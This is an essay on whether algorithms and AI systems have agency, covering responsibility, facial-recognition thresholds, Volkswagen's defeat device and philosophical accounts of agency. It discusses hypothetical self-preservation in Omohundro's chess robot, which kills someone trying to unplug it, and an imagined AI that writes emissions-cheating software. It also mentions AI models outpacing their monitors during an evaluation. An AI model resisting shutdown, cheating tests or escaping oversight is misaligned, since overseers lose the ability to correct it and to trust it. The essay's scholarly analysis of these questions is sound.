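# Do Algorithms Have Agency? Human and Machine Agency and the Fear of Losing Control

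## What it means to ask who acts when an algorithm decides

Computer programs rank search results, screen job applications and pick faces out of a crowd. When a program produces a result that someone objects to, people disagree about whether to attribute it to the engineers who built the program, the organisation that runs it, or the program itself. In *Questioning Algorithms and Agency*, Michele Willson (2020) suggested that some of the anxieties and desires around algorithms concern agency and control, and that these concerns are closely linked to whether people perceive an algorithm's agency as human or as lying within the technology.

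Willson made the suggestion about facial biometrics, the use of measurements of the face to identify people, and it may not apply to a credit score or a news feed. It is also a claim about perception, so it could be true even if no algorithm is an agent. And it doesn't specify whether people fear a machine that seems to act by itself or the people they suspect of hiding behind it. The suggestion therefore needs testing, which requires terms with fixed meanings. "Agency" most needs a definition, because the same program can have agency in one ordinary sense of the word and lack it in another.

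### The terms

An algorithm is a set of instructions. In *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance*, Introna and Wood (2004) trace the word to the Latinised name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century mathematician. They add that a computer cannot use an algorithm until programmers translate it into code, and that software consists of many coded algorithms linked together. A face-recognition product is therefore a large collection of algorithms. To find anyone, it also needs a camera, a store of photographs and someone who responds to its alarms.

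An algorithmic system is the program together with the data, machines, organisation and people that let it affect the world. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, defines such systems more narrowly in its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), as "applications" that sort, classify, recommend or decide. Yet it lists programmers, data workers, sellers, users and public institutions among those involved in these applications. The broader definition does not settle who acts, but it keeps these people and institutions under consideration.

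Agency is the capacity to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense of this from a narrow one. In the broad sense, things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, as acid acts on metal, so agency is virtually everywhere. In the narrow sense, agency is the performance of intentional actions, an idea that goes back to Aristotle and that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson shaped in the twentieth century. On this view, you can do something unintentionally, but only by doing something else intentionally. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you knew nothing about, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because you turned on the light on purpose.

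A face-recognition program is an agent in the broad sense, and so is the lens of its camera. Whether the program could be an agent in the narrow sense depends on whether it has anything like beliefs and intentions, which philosophers dispute. Barandiaran and colleagues, whom the encyclopedia discusses, proposed an intermediate definition, "minimal agency", which requires no mental states. A minimal agent is a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. It must also maintain itself through metabolism, so bacteria qualify but existing artificial systems do not. Because the answer depends on the definition, anyone who asserts or denies that an algorithm has agency needs to say what they mean by the term.

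Autonomy also has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that in moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on authentic thoughts and motivations and can control their own behaviour. Computer scientists usually use a less demanding sense, in which a system is autonomous if it performs complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods, without a human in the loop. Computational autonomy, the ability of a program to run, take in data and produce results that nobody specified step by step, is a form of this second kind. Companies now sell "AI agents", systems that pursue a task over many steps and carry out actions with software tools. Calling these products agents advertises computational autonomy but does not show that they have agency in the philosophers' sense.

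Control is the ability to set what a system does, to foresee it, and to stop or correct it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. The Council of Europe observed that designers and operators usually fix the aim, the input data and the optimisation target, but often don't know what information the system relies on to reach a decision. They can direct the system and stop it without being able to fully foresee what it will do. Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or a system while keeping some interest in the result. People delegate to both junior colleagues and dishwashers, so delegating a task does not settle whether the recipient is an agent.

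### Cause, agent and answerable party

People use the question "Who is responsible?" to ask at least three things: what caused the outcome, who acted, and who must answer for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate the senses of the word. A party can be responsible in the sense that it caused something, has a role with tasks or duties, is legally liable, or deserves moral blame or praise.

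Causation is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the main one, and events and facts can be causes as well as people and machines. In practice, many things pass this test. Over two years in the 1980s, Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and weak follow-up on accident reports as contributing factors. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, concluded that it is hard to blame a single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

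Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the party must have a causal connection with the outcome, some knowledge of the possible consequences, and the freedom to have chosen otherwise. A programmer may meet the first condition but not the second. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but cannot be morally or legally responsible, because no legal system recognises it as a person and, in their view, it cannot choose to act otherwise. A company or a police force can be both morally and legally responsible. Porter and colleagues still list the AI system among the "actors", so in their scheme something can be an actor without being morally or legally responsible for anything.

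Someone can also be responsible for an outcome without having acted, so identifying the responsible party does not establish who acted. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for what a child does. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a party can be vicariously responsible in law without any causal contribution. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, hold that causation is necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. One could defend their position by counting the captain's command as a causal contribution, but then nearly everyone with authority would cause nearly everything that happens under it. It seems better to accept that societies sometimes decide who will be responsible before anyone has caused anything.

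### A camera in a shopping street

An example with invented figures shows how these questions differ. In one afternoon, a police camera in a shopping street scans 50,000 faces, and 10 of them belong to people on a police watchlist.

The system follows the sequence that Introna and Wood described. The camera captures a face, and the software standardises the image and reduces it to a string of numbers called a template. The software then compares the template with those of the people on the list. If the similarity reaches a number called the face-match threshold, an alarm alerts an operator to check the match and decide what to do. Somebody has to choose this threshold, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, describes as a configurable parameter.

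Suppose the police pick a loose threshold. The software flags 8 of the 10 listed people and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 49,990, so 10 of its 18 alerts (56%) are wrong. Under a strict threshold, it flags 6 of the listed people and wrongly flags 1 other person, so 1 of its 7 alerts (14%) is wrong. The strict threshold wrongly flags nine fewer people but misses two more of the people the police are looking for. No setting of this software eliminates both kinds of error, and mathematics alone cannot determine how much inconvenience to strangers is justified to find one more suspect.

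The loose setting has some basis in evidence. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory tested a commercial system with a list of 18,000 images. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system recognised 89% of listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of the rest, or roughly nine people in a crowd of 50,000. The false-alert rate is uncertain because the laboratory scaled it down from a run with 180,000 images in which only three of the 401 test subjects set off a false alert. At thresholds of 61 and above, there were no false alerts.

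London's police currently get better results than the invented camera. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers a day at Oxford Circus, 23 July, when the crowd was almost the same size. The system compared an estimated 50,465 faces with a list of 18,100 and produced 12 alerts. Officers confirmed 11 as correct and left one unconfirmed. Four people were arrested, one case had another outcome, and seven led to no action.

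The error rate of such cameras also depends on whether false alerts are divided by all alerts or by all faces scanned. In Croydon on 9 January, 1 of 9 alerts was false, or 11%. The police recorded 0.01%, because they divided by the 7,720 faces that the camera scanned. Both figures are correct, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the first, while a shopper can use the second to judge how likely a false alert is. The share of alerts that are false also depends on who walks past. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's police put their false alerts at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's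 summary of a newspaper report. That is about the same error rate per face, even though the only alert was false.

Behind the 18 alerts of the invented example stand a number of human choices.

| Choice | Who makes it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor's engineers | Which faces the software tells apart well and which it confuses |
| Threshold | The police staff who configure the system | Whether there are 18 alerts or 7 |
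| Watchlist | The officers who compile it | Whom the police are looking for, and how many strangers resemble someone on the list |
| Deployment | The commander who picks the street and the hour | Whose faces pass the camera |
| Stop in the street | The officer who receives the alert | Whether an alert turns into an encounter with the police |

Some of these choices have effects that are easy to miss. The National Physical Laboratory treats false alerts as roughly proportional to the length of the list, so a list a tenth as long should produce a tenth as many. It also found statistically significant differences in false alerts between ethnic and gender groups at thresholds of 50 and below. Staff who lower the threshold to catch more suspects may therefore also change which groups are wrongly flagged more often.

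A facial recognition similarity score affects a person when police stop them because of it. London officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, although he showed them several identity documents, the South West Londoner reported. In the United States, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the country after false matches, as of March 2026. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) also attributes the failure in Florida to how police acted on a match, treating it as grounds for arrest when it was only a lead to investigate.

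The table has no step in which a person looked at 50,000 faces and chose these eighteen. People decided how the software would learn to compare faces and how similar two faces had to be to count as a match, but the program alone picked the matches, and nobody could have listed the names in advance.

Suppose an officer stops one of the nine strangers whom the software flags at the loose setting but would have passed over at the strict one. The causes include the threshold, the list, the camera's position, the program's comparison and the officer's decision. They may also include a shadow across her face, since Introna and Wood reported that the software of their day could mistake shadows for facial features. If any of these had been missing in this case, she would not have been stopped. Nobody considers a shadow an agent, so listing the causes does not by itself establish who acted. The police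 force may also have to answer in court for a stop that a single officer made. Even when the causes and the legal responsibility are settled, as they can be in principle, people will still disagree about whether the program did anything.

### Four answers

On the human-agency view, only people act, and the system carries out their choices. On the machine-agency view, some algorithmic systems meet the conditions for being agents themselves. On the distributed view, people and machines produce action together, and it cannot be attributed to any one of them alone. On the ascription view, agency is a status that observers grant or withhold in a social setting.

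People who hold these views can agree on every number in the street example. They disagree first about whether agency requires intentions, goals of some kind, or only making a difference to what happens. Their answer determines how they interpret the step that no person took, the selection of the eighteen faces. They also disagree about whether one can divide an action into a human share and a machine share, and about whether whoever acts must also answer for the action.

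The deepest disagreement is about what kind of fact agency is. Holders of the human, machine and distributed views all think the question of who acts has a right answer regardless of what onlookers believe. Holders of the ascription view think the answer depends largely on what onlookers do and say. These positions lead to different readings of Willson's thesis. If only people act, someone who dreads the camera as a being with its own designs is mistaken, and better information might correct the mistake. If observers confer agency, there may be no mistake to correct, and the dread is part of what makes the camera an agent.

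## The view that only people act and the system carries out their choices

People who hold the human-agency view attribute a trading program's bid for shares to those who wrote the program, connected it to the exchange and gave it money to spend. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued for this view in *AI Anxiety* (2017), after Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could get out of control. They thought much of this fear came from three mistakes. People looked at programs and forgot the humans around them, confused a computer's autonomy with a person's, and imagined future AI without the human decisions that would have to come first.

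### Programs and systems

A program consists of lines of code, and it affects the world only once someone installs it in a machine that does something people care about, such as switching on a furnace or steering an aircraft. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate this with a stock exchange. A trading program takes in data and puts out data. The exchange includes the program, the people who connected it, and everyone who treats its output as an offer to buy. If nobody recognised the output as an offer, no shares would change hands.

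Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for focusing on the program and overlooking the people around it. Later researchers borrowed the term for a questionnaire on AI anxiety. Johnson and Verdicchio find this blindness in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes a machine that improves itself, plans in secret and then attacks humanity. They compare a future AI that runs without people to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading after nobody wants money and the shares no longer represent companies.

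The comparison with a stock exchange suits some machines better than others. A stock exchange without people makes no sense, because shares exist only while people recognise them, but a furnace heats a room whatever anyone thinks about heat. People have to install, fuel and repair the furnace, but nobody has to be present when it overheats. People can therefore be part of a system without controlling it when it fails.

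### From a computer's autonomy to a person's

In a companion paper, *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio define an artefact as autonomous to the extent that its course of action depends on conditions it meets while running, without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without help, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because its programmer fixed every step in advance. A trading agent that finds two equally good companies and uses a random number to choose which to buy is more autonomous than one that prompts its owner to choose, although it has no more interest in the outcome.

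According to Johnson and Verdicchio, non-experts who hear that a machine is autonomous imagine something with free will and interests of its own. They infer that programming cannot restrain it, and they become afraid. Willson's suggestion about agency and control is similar but doesn't include this explanation of how the fear arises. *AI Anxiety* offers no survey or experiment to support the explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

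Johnson and Verdicchio's main example of the confusion is a chess-playing robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, counts against murder. It also robs banks to pay for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio object that words like "drive" and "self-protection" describe people and apply to the robot only as metaphors. They also argue that the robot could stab someone only if humans had supplied the knife, an arm, sensors to locate the victim and software to guide the blade, or the means of acquiring them.

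Omohundro's argument doesn't require the robot to have human feelings, so the objection about metaphors doesn't quite answer it. The robot only has to be able to calculate that being switched off would lower its score. The question about the knife is a better objection, but how strong it is depends on the machine. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio point out that a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users could only produce tweets and could not learn to use online banking. An AI agent with a web browser has no such limit. A human decision still lies behind whatever the agent does, because somebody gave it the browser, but probably for ordinary errands. That decision explains a later bank robbery much less than giving a chess robot a knife would explain a stabbing.

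### What Johnson and Verdicchio conclude

Johnson and Verdicchio's third complaint is that people jump to the end of a path of development without considering the steps. Humans would have to decide which research to fund, what to build, where to install it and how to monitor it, so nothing about computation makes any particular future inevitable. They say that nobody has proved or entirely refuted computationalism, the theory that mental processes are computations which a computer could in principle reproduce. Even if the theory were true, they argue, people would have made many decisions on the way to a superintelligent machine.

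Johnson and Verdicchio write that there are good reasons for anxiety about AI, but that it should be directed at the people who invest in AI, design it, embed it in institutions and decide when it has been tested enough. They grant that inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control. People may still be able to turn the machines off, but the more they depend on the machines, the more serious the consequences of doing so. They add that humans do not always have common interests, and that AI is likely to serve some people and not others. They conclude that "fear and trepidation are justified" because people will decide what kind of AI there is.

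Others have since argued that fear of the machine is convenient for its makers. Jan Wasserziehr, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) similarly argues that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them for their own purposes. As evidence that the systems are tools, the paper points out that the manufacturer or operator modifies a system when it fails to serve its purpose. That evidence is weak, because employers also retrain staff who perform badly.

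### The Volkswagen software

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect emissions tests and turned on the emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted as much as 40 times the legal limit.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the fraud to work out how people and artefacts act together. They distinguish causal agency, which means making a difference to events, from intentional agency, which means acting from intentions. The software had causal agency, but only the humans had intentional agency. Neither concept covers the whole fraud, so they add "triadic agency", which joins a user, a designer and an artefact. The user is whoever commissions the artefact, here Volkswagen's top management, which wanted a car that met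 both its performance targets and the emissions standard. The engineers were the designers. The artefact was the software, which did the switching that the fraud depended on.

When Johnson and Verdicchio wrote, management was blaming the engineers, who had allegedly been afraid to report that the engines could not meet the standard without significant investment. They think management could still be responsible, because it had intentionally set both goals, and one could also trace the fraud to a corporate culture in which engineers feared failure. They knew of nobody who had suggested the software was responsible.

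This account gives machines a larger role than the slogan "only people act" suggests. Johnson and Verdicchio write that the agency behind such events is neither singular nor exclusively human, and they include the defeat device in it, so their account doesn't support the claim that the software did nothing. They do reserve intentions and responsibility for people.

They also imagine a future Volkswagen that has replaced its engineers with an advanced AI. Management tells the AI to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive, and the AI writes software that cheats. In their view, the AI did not intend to cheat, because it is still software running on a computer. They look instead at the earlier triad that produced the AI. Management may have asked for a system that would solve problems legally or not. The engineers may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law,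 or neglected to ask what it would be used for. If a machine designed the AI, they go back further until they reach a human.

They give a practical reason for holding only humans responsible. Responsibility, they say, is a way to motivate people to behave in particular ways, so it should fall on those who can make bad outcomes less likely. This is a good reason to hold managers responsible, but it would be just as good if the AI had acted. To deny that the AI acted intentionally, they have to claim that computation and intention are different kinds of thing, and they admit they have no decisive evidence against computationalism.

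Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, tries to supply the missing argument for language models. A thermometer that displays 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet calls the thermometer's kind of meaning derived and the person's intrinsic. On this account, an agent can be morally responsible only if it can commit itself to an action and recognise the action as its own, which requires intrinsic meaning. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and then usually draws one at random. Keshet argues that this draw makes the model's answers vary but does not make them choices.

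That last point seems right, since randomness doesn't make a coin any freer than a clock. The disputed premise is that the model's internal states mean nothing to the model. Keshet defends it partly by describing training as the prediction of human text, with no sampling of the model's own output. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the better ones. This doesn't show that a model has intentions, but it does mean that the statistics of human text no longer fully explain its behavior.

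### Starting a machine and delegating to it

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) defends the human-agency view without relying on a theory of meaning. The example is a fully automated car factory in which a person presses a start button at the beginning of each production cycle. The robots do the rest and cannot stop until they finish the car or fail. One day a part is missing, so the robots adapt other parts to replace it, and the finished car works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to change the design, and argues that they executed a program that already provided for adaptation and would have done nothing if no one had pressed the button.

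Calderonio thinks it is better to say that the person "activated" the factory than that they delegated the job to it. In traditional delegation, the other party accepts the task and takes on responsibility for it, but a factory cannot refuse. A person woken by an alarm clock can still choose to stay in bed. If a programmer added a rule that made the machine disobey at random, Calderonio argues, the disobedience would express the programmer's will. This idea of delegation is narrower than the everyday one, in which people delegate the washing-up to a dishwasher.

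Calderonio describes the button as a lasting control relationship between human and machine, but the person in the factory example has little control. They did not foresee the makeshift part and could have prevented the robots from fitting it only by not pressing the button. Being able to refrain may be enough to make someone answerable for starting a dangerous machine, but they lost control in the ordinary sense when the cycle began. The button is also easier to identify in a factory that needs a new press for every car than in software that someone starts once and that then responds to events for years.

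Enzo Fenoglio, of the computer science department at University College London, reaches a similar conclusion but keeps the word "delegation". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes agentic AI as delegated human agency, in which people define the objectives, constraints and stopping conditions, and the system selects and carries out operations within that frame. Fenoglio separates accountability from the ability to govern a process while it runs. A program can take a path that nobody intended, faster than its monitors can follow, as AI models did in a security incident during an evaluation in July 2026. Fenoglio accepts that people can lose control this way, but argues that accountability stays with them rather than moving to the machine, because they set the goal, the permissions and the boundary.

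How much of the frame people define depends on how they give instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that because agents work from vague requests, users hand over considerable authority over how to do a task along with the task itself. A user who types "sort out my travel for next week" has set a loose objective and hardly any constraints. The developer will have set some other constraints without knowing anything about the trip. The agent's software determines the rest, which is a good deal.

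Fenoglio holds that this discretion, however large, isn't agency. An agent must have a place in a practice where others can challenge its commitments and hold it to account, and greater ability doesn't give a system such a place. More capable models therefore wouldn't refute the view. But because no behaviour could count as evidence against it, it will not persuade anyone who thinks that pursuing goals is enough for agency. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required standing.

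### When nobody foresaw the result

One objection to the human-agency view is that no human may have intended what happened. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of a responsibility gap, imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then injures a child. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog this goal and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. Their reply is fair, since anyone can foresee that a running robot might hit something.

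This view is harder to apply when many steps separate a person's decision from the outcome. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. Over several rounds, it may change a clause to the client's disadvantage, and nobody may be able to trace the change to a particular human decision. The developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires for fault, and the lawyer may be too far removed from the change. The system cannot bear legal duties, so responsibility dissipates among the people involved.

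Calderonio responds to such cases by arguing that people can foresee that a system will make errors without foreseeing each one. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill the wrong person and can choose not to activate it. Chiappetta and Mahari offer another answer, although they present it as a proposal for oversight. Developers decide how much memory a system keeps, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use without approval. If they can turn these features up or down, the unpredictability is partly their choice. Chiappetta and Mahari would score systems from 0 to 4 on five features of intentional behaviour, such as foresight and persistence over time, and increase supervision as the average score rises. They estimate that the contract system would score about 3 and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses. They have not yet validated the test.

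A third answer comes from the philosophy of action. If you count as alerting a burglar when you turn on a light on purpose, without knowing he is there, then a firm that deploys a system on purpose could be said to do whatever follows, foreseen or not. But this works for the light because no other agent comes between the switch and the burglar. If you let an electrician into a client's house and the electrician steals a watch, you did not steal it. Treating the contract system like the light assumes that the system is not an agent, so this answer is consistent with the human-agency view but cannot be used to prove it.

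### When many people each did a little

A second objection is that, although people acted, perhaps none of them did enough to count as the one who acted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how responsibility, control and knowledge are scattered among the companies behind an AI agent, so that none sees the whole risk. The European Union's AI Act gives duties to model and system providers but leaves out many of the firms that supply the tools agents use. Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers, summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), suggest that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

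A result is still the work of people when each contributes only a little, as when five people push a car off a cliff. But those five share a purpose, while the firms in a supply chain may know nothing of one another. Although a single company can form a purpose through its managers, as Volkswagen did, a chain of companies often has nobody who decides for the whole. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to tell who is responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites research suggesting that firms may deliberately introduce this problem into supply chains.

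Legal scholars have responded by dividing responsibility among several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would allocate it by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible. *Governing AI Agents* suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Both are sensible ways to decide who should pay. But a party's resources have no bearing on whether it acted, so such rules can work well even if the view that only people act is false.

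### How far back the human decision can be

Johnson and Verdicchio concede that as machines take over more of the work, human decisions will become more distant from what the machines do. They maintain that a human will still have made some decision at some point, and that tracing a mishap to people, at least to their negligence, would be difficult but not impossible.

This is almost certainly true, but it is not enough to show that only people act. A couple's decision to have a child is necessary for everything the child later does, yet if their grown son commits a burglary, nobody says the parents committed it. Calderonio replies that children become independent, while an AI system always needs activation and input. This reply depends on a difference between the system and the son, so defenders of the human-agency view must show that whatever lies between the human decision and the result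 differs from a grown son. Their view therefore depends on claims such as Keshet's, that the difference is intrinsic meaning, or Fenoglio's, that it is a place in a practice of accountability.

Tracing an outcome back to a remote decision can still be useful if the person who made the decision knew enough to expect this kind of outcome and could have prevented it. By that standard, a manager who orders an AI to pass an emissions test at no extra cost, and never asks how, is closely connected to the fraud even if a machine wrote all the software. The inventor of the diesel engine is not, although the fraud could not have happened without the invention.

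The police camera in the shopping street passes this test fairly well. At the loose setting it flagged 18 people, 10 of them wrongly. The program could not add anyone to the watchlist, move the camera or stop a passer-by, and its alerts mattered only because officers treated them as grounds to approach someone. The staff who chose the setting did not choose the woman whom an officer stopped. But if they had seen the test results, they could expect about ten such errors in an afternoon, compared with one at the strict setting. In that case, they knowingly accepted a rate of error that included the mistake about her.

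The answer would change if the software confused members of one ethnic group more often and nobody had tested for it. The staff would then have caused the extra false alerts unknowingly, and the next question would be whether the vendor or the police should have run the test. Johnson and Verdicchio's triad also needs a separate place for the officer in the street, because it covers only the police force that commissioned the system, the vendor's engineers who designed it and the software itself as the artefact. Volkswagen's drivers could be left out because they had no part in the fraud, but the officer can compare the photograph with the woman and let her walk on.

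On the human-agency view, selecting the eighteen faces was a calculation that several people had arranged. The only actions were those of the people who chose the threshold, sent the camera to that street and stopped the woman.

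## The view that some algorithmic systems are agents themselves

People who think some algorithmic systems are agents accept that humans write a program, give it a task and switch it on. They deny that this rules out the program as an agent, because an employee still acts herself when others have trained her, given her instructions and sent her out on a job. They disagree about what a program must be able to do to count as an agent. Some require only that it respond to events, change without prompting and learn. Others require that it have goals, options and control over its own behaviour, which the philosopher Christian List considers enough for free will.

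### Agents without minds

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the best-known undemanding account of agency, which has three conditions. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state. A system can meet these conditions without beliefs, emotions or free will, and programs, animals and organisations can all meet them.

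In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Giacomo Figà-Talamanca illustrates the conditions for agency with a self-driving car that receives news of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. The example fits interactivity better than adaptability, since a car that always takes the quickest open road follows the same rule before and after the news. The car would be adaptable if, after several delays on one road, it learned to avoid that road at rush hour.

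Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that someone chooses to observe. For example, suppose a spam filter learns from the messages its user deletes. If you observe only the incoming messages and the filter's verdicts, its rules change from month to month, so it is adaptable. If you also observe the numbers it stores, you find that it updates them with a single formula that never changes, so it is not adaptable. Both descriptions are accurate. This brings the account close to the ascription view, but it doesn't make every description equally useful. A human brain presumably follows fixed laws at the level of molecules, but we still say that people learn.

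The police camera's face matcher is a weak candidate for agency at any level of description its operators are likely to use. It responds to images, but it does nothing between them, and its rules stay the same until the vendor sends an update.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, later argued that language models act successfully without understanding anything. Floridi contrasts them with a sea wave, which changes the world but cannot learn to do so more effectively. ChatGPT could learn, since its developers had improved its conversation by reinforcement learning. As part of the evidence that it lacked intelligence, Floridi listed failures such as a silly answer when asked the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Floridi noted even then that such errors soon disappear, and current models have no trouble with riddles of this kind. The claim about agency doesn't depend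 on these failures, and if the systems turn out to be intelligent, that is a further reason to call them agents.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find Floridi's idea of agency too liberal. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being pushed towards it by the wind is not. Likewise, a system's output is not an action just because the system produced it. Floridi's contrast with the wave partly answers this objection, but learning can't be all that separates an action from an event, because people's bodies also learn to sweat sooner in the heat, and sweating is not an action.

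### Agency by degrees

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) identify four features that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but decline to draw a line between agents and other systems. The features are the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world with no human in between (directness of impact), acts as if it were built to achieve a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time or predicts far ahead (long-term planning).

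Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers and takes the notes. Given only the topic, a more agentic system finds and summarises the papers itself. The user no longer has to choose which papers matter, and may no longer be able to.

The police face matcher and an AI agent that books a trip differ on all four features.

| Feature | Police face matcher | AI agent that books a trip |
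|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Training determined how it compares faces, but comparing them is all it can do | The user gives a place and a time, and the software works out the rest |
| Directness of impact | Low, because an officer decides whether to stop anyone | High, if it can pay without asking |
| Goal-directedness | Its training objective concerned similarity between faces, not arrests | It keeps working until it has a complete booking |
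| Long-term planning | None, because it compares each face separately | The choice of hotel depends on the train, and the train on the meeting |

A system can have one of these features and hardly any agency. Chan and colleagues regard many factory robots as highly autonomous but not as agents, because they affect only the product they are making. A landmine has a very direct impact, but nobody would call it even slightly agentic. The list is therefore more useful for comparing similar systems than for deciding whether something is an agent.

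Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They attribute this belief to Johnson and Verdicchio, who wrote that designers control the behaviour of computational artefacts. This is a little unfair, since Johnson and Verdicchio also granted that badly bounded AI can get out of control. The real disagreement is about the effects of calling machines agents. Johnson and Verdicchio worry that it hides the people behind the machine. Chan and colleagues share that worry, but think that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own agency.

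### Behaviour that depends on its consequences

Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as acting "as if" one had an objective. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this kind of description. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do whatever would serve those goals if its beliefs were true. You can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, without reading any of its code. From the physical stance, you would have to work out what the electricity in its chips will do. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system.

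This definition can wrongly count an object as an agent because of a coincidence. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example to explain what a description of actual behaviour misses. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. *Discovering Agents* therefore defines agents as systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

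They illustrate the definition with a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

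and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position stopped affecting whether it got any cheese, it would no longer adjust to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. It would also stop adjusting to the cheese if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system. One assumption is that agents always choose what is best by their own standards,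 which is not true of people or mice.

Some familiar machines pass the test only when considered together with their makers. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat will keep turning the cooler on whenever the room is cold. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the trained program usually does not, because its policy is frozen.

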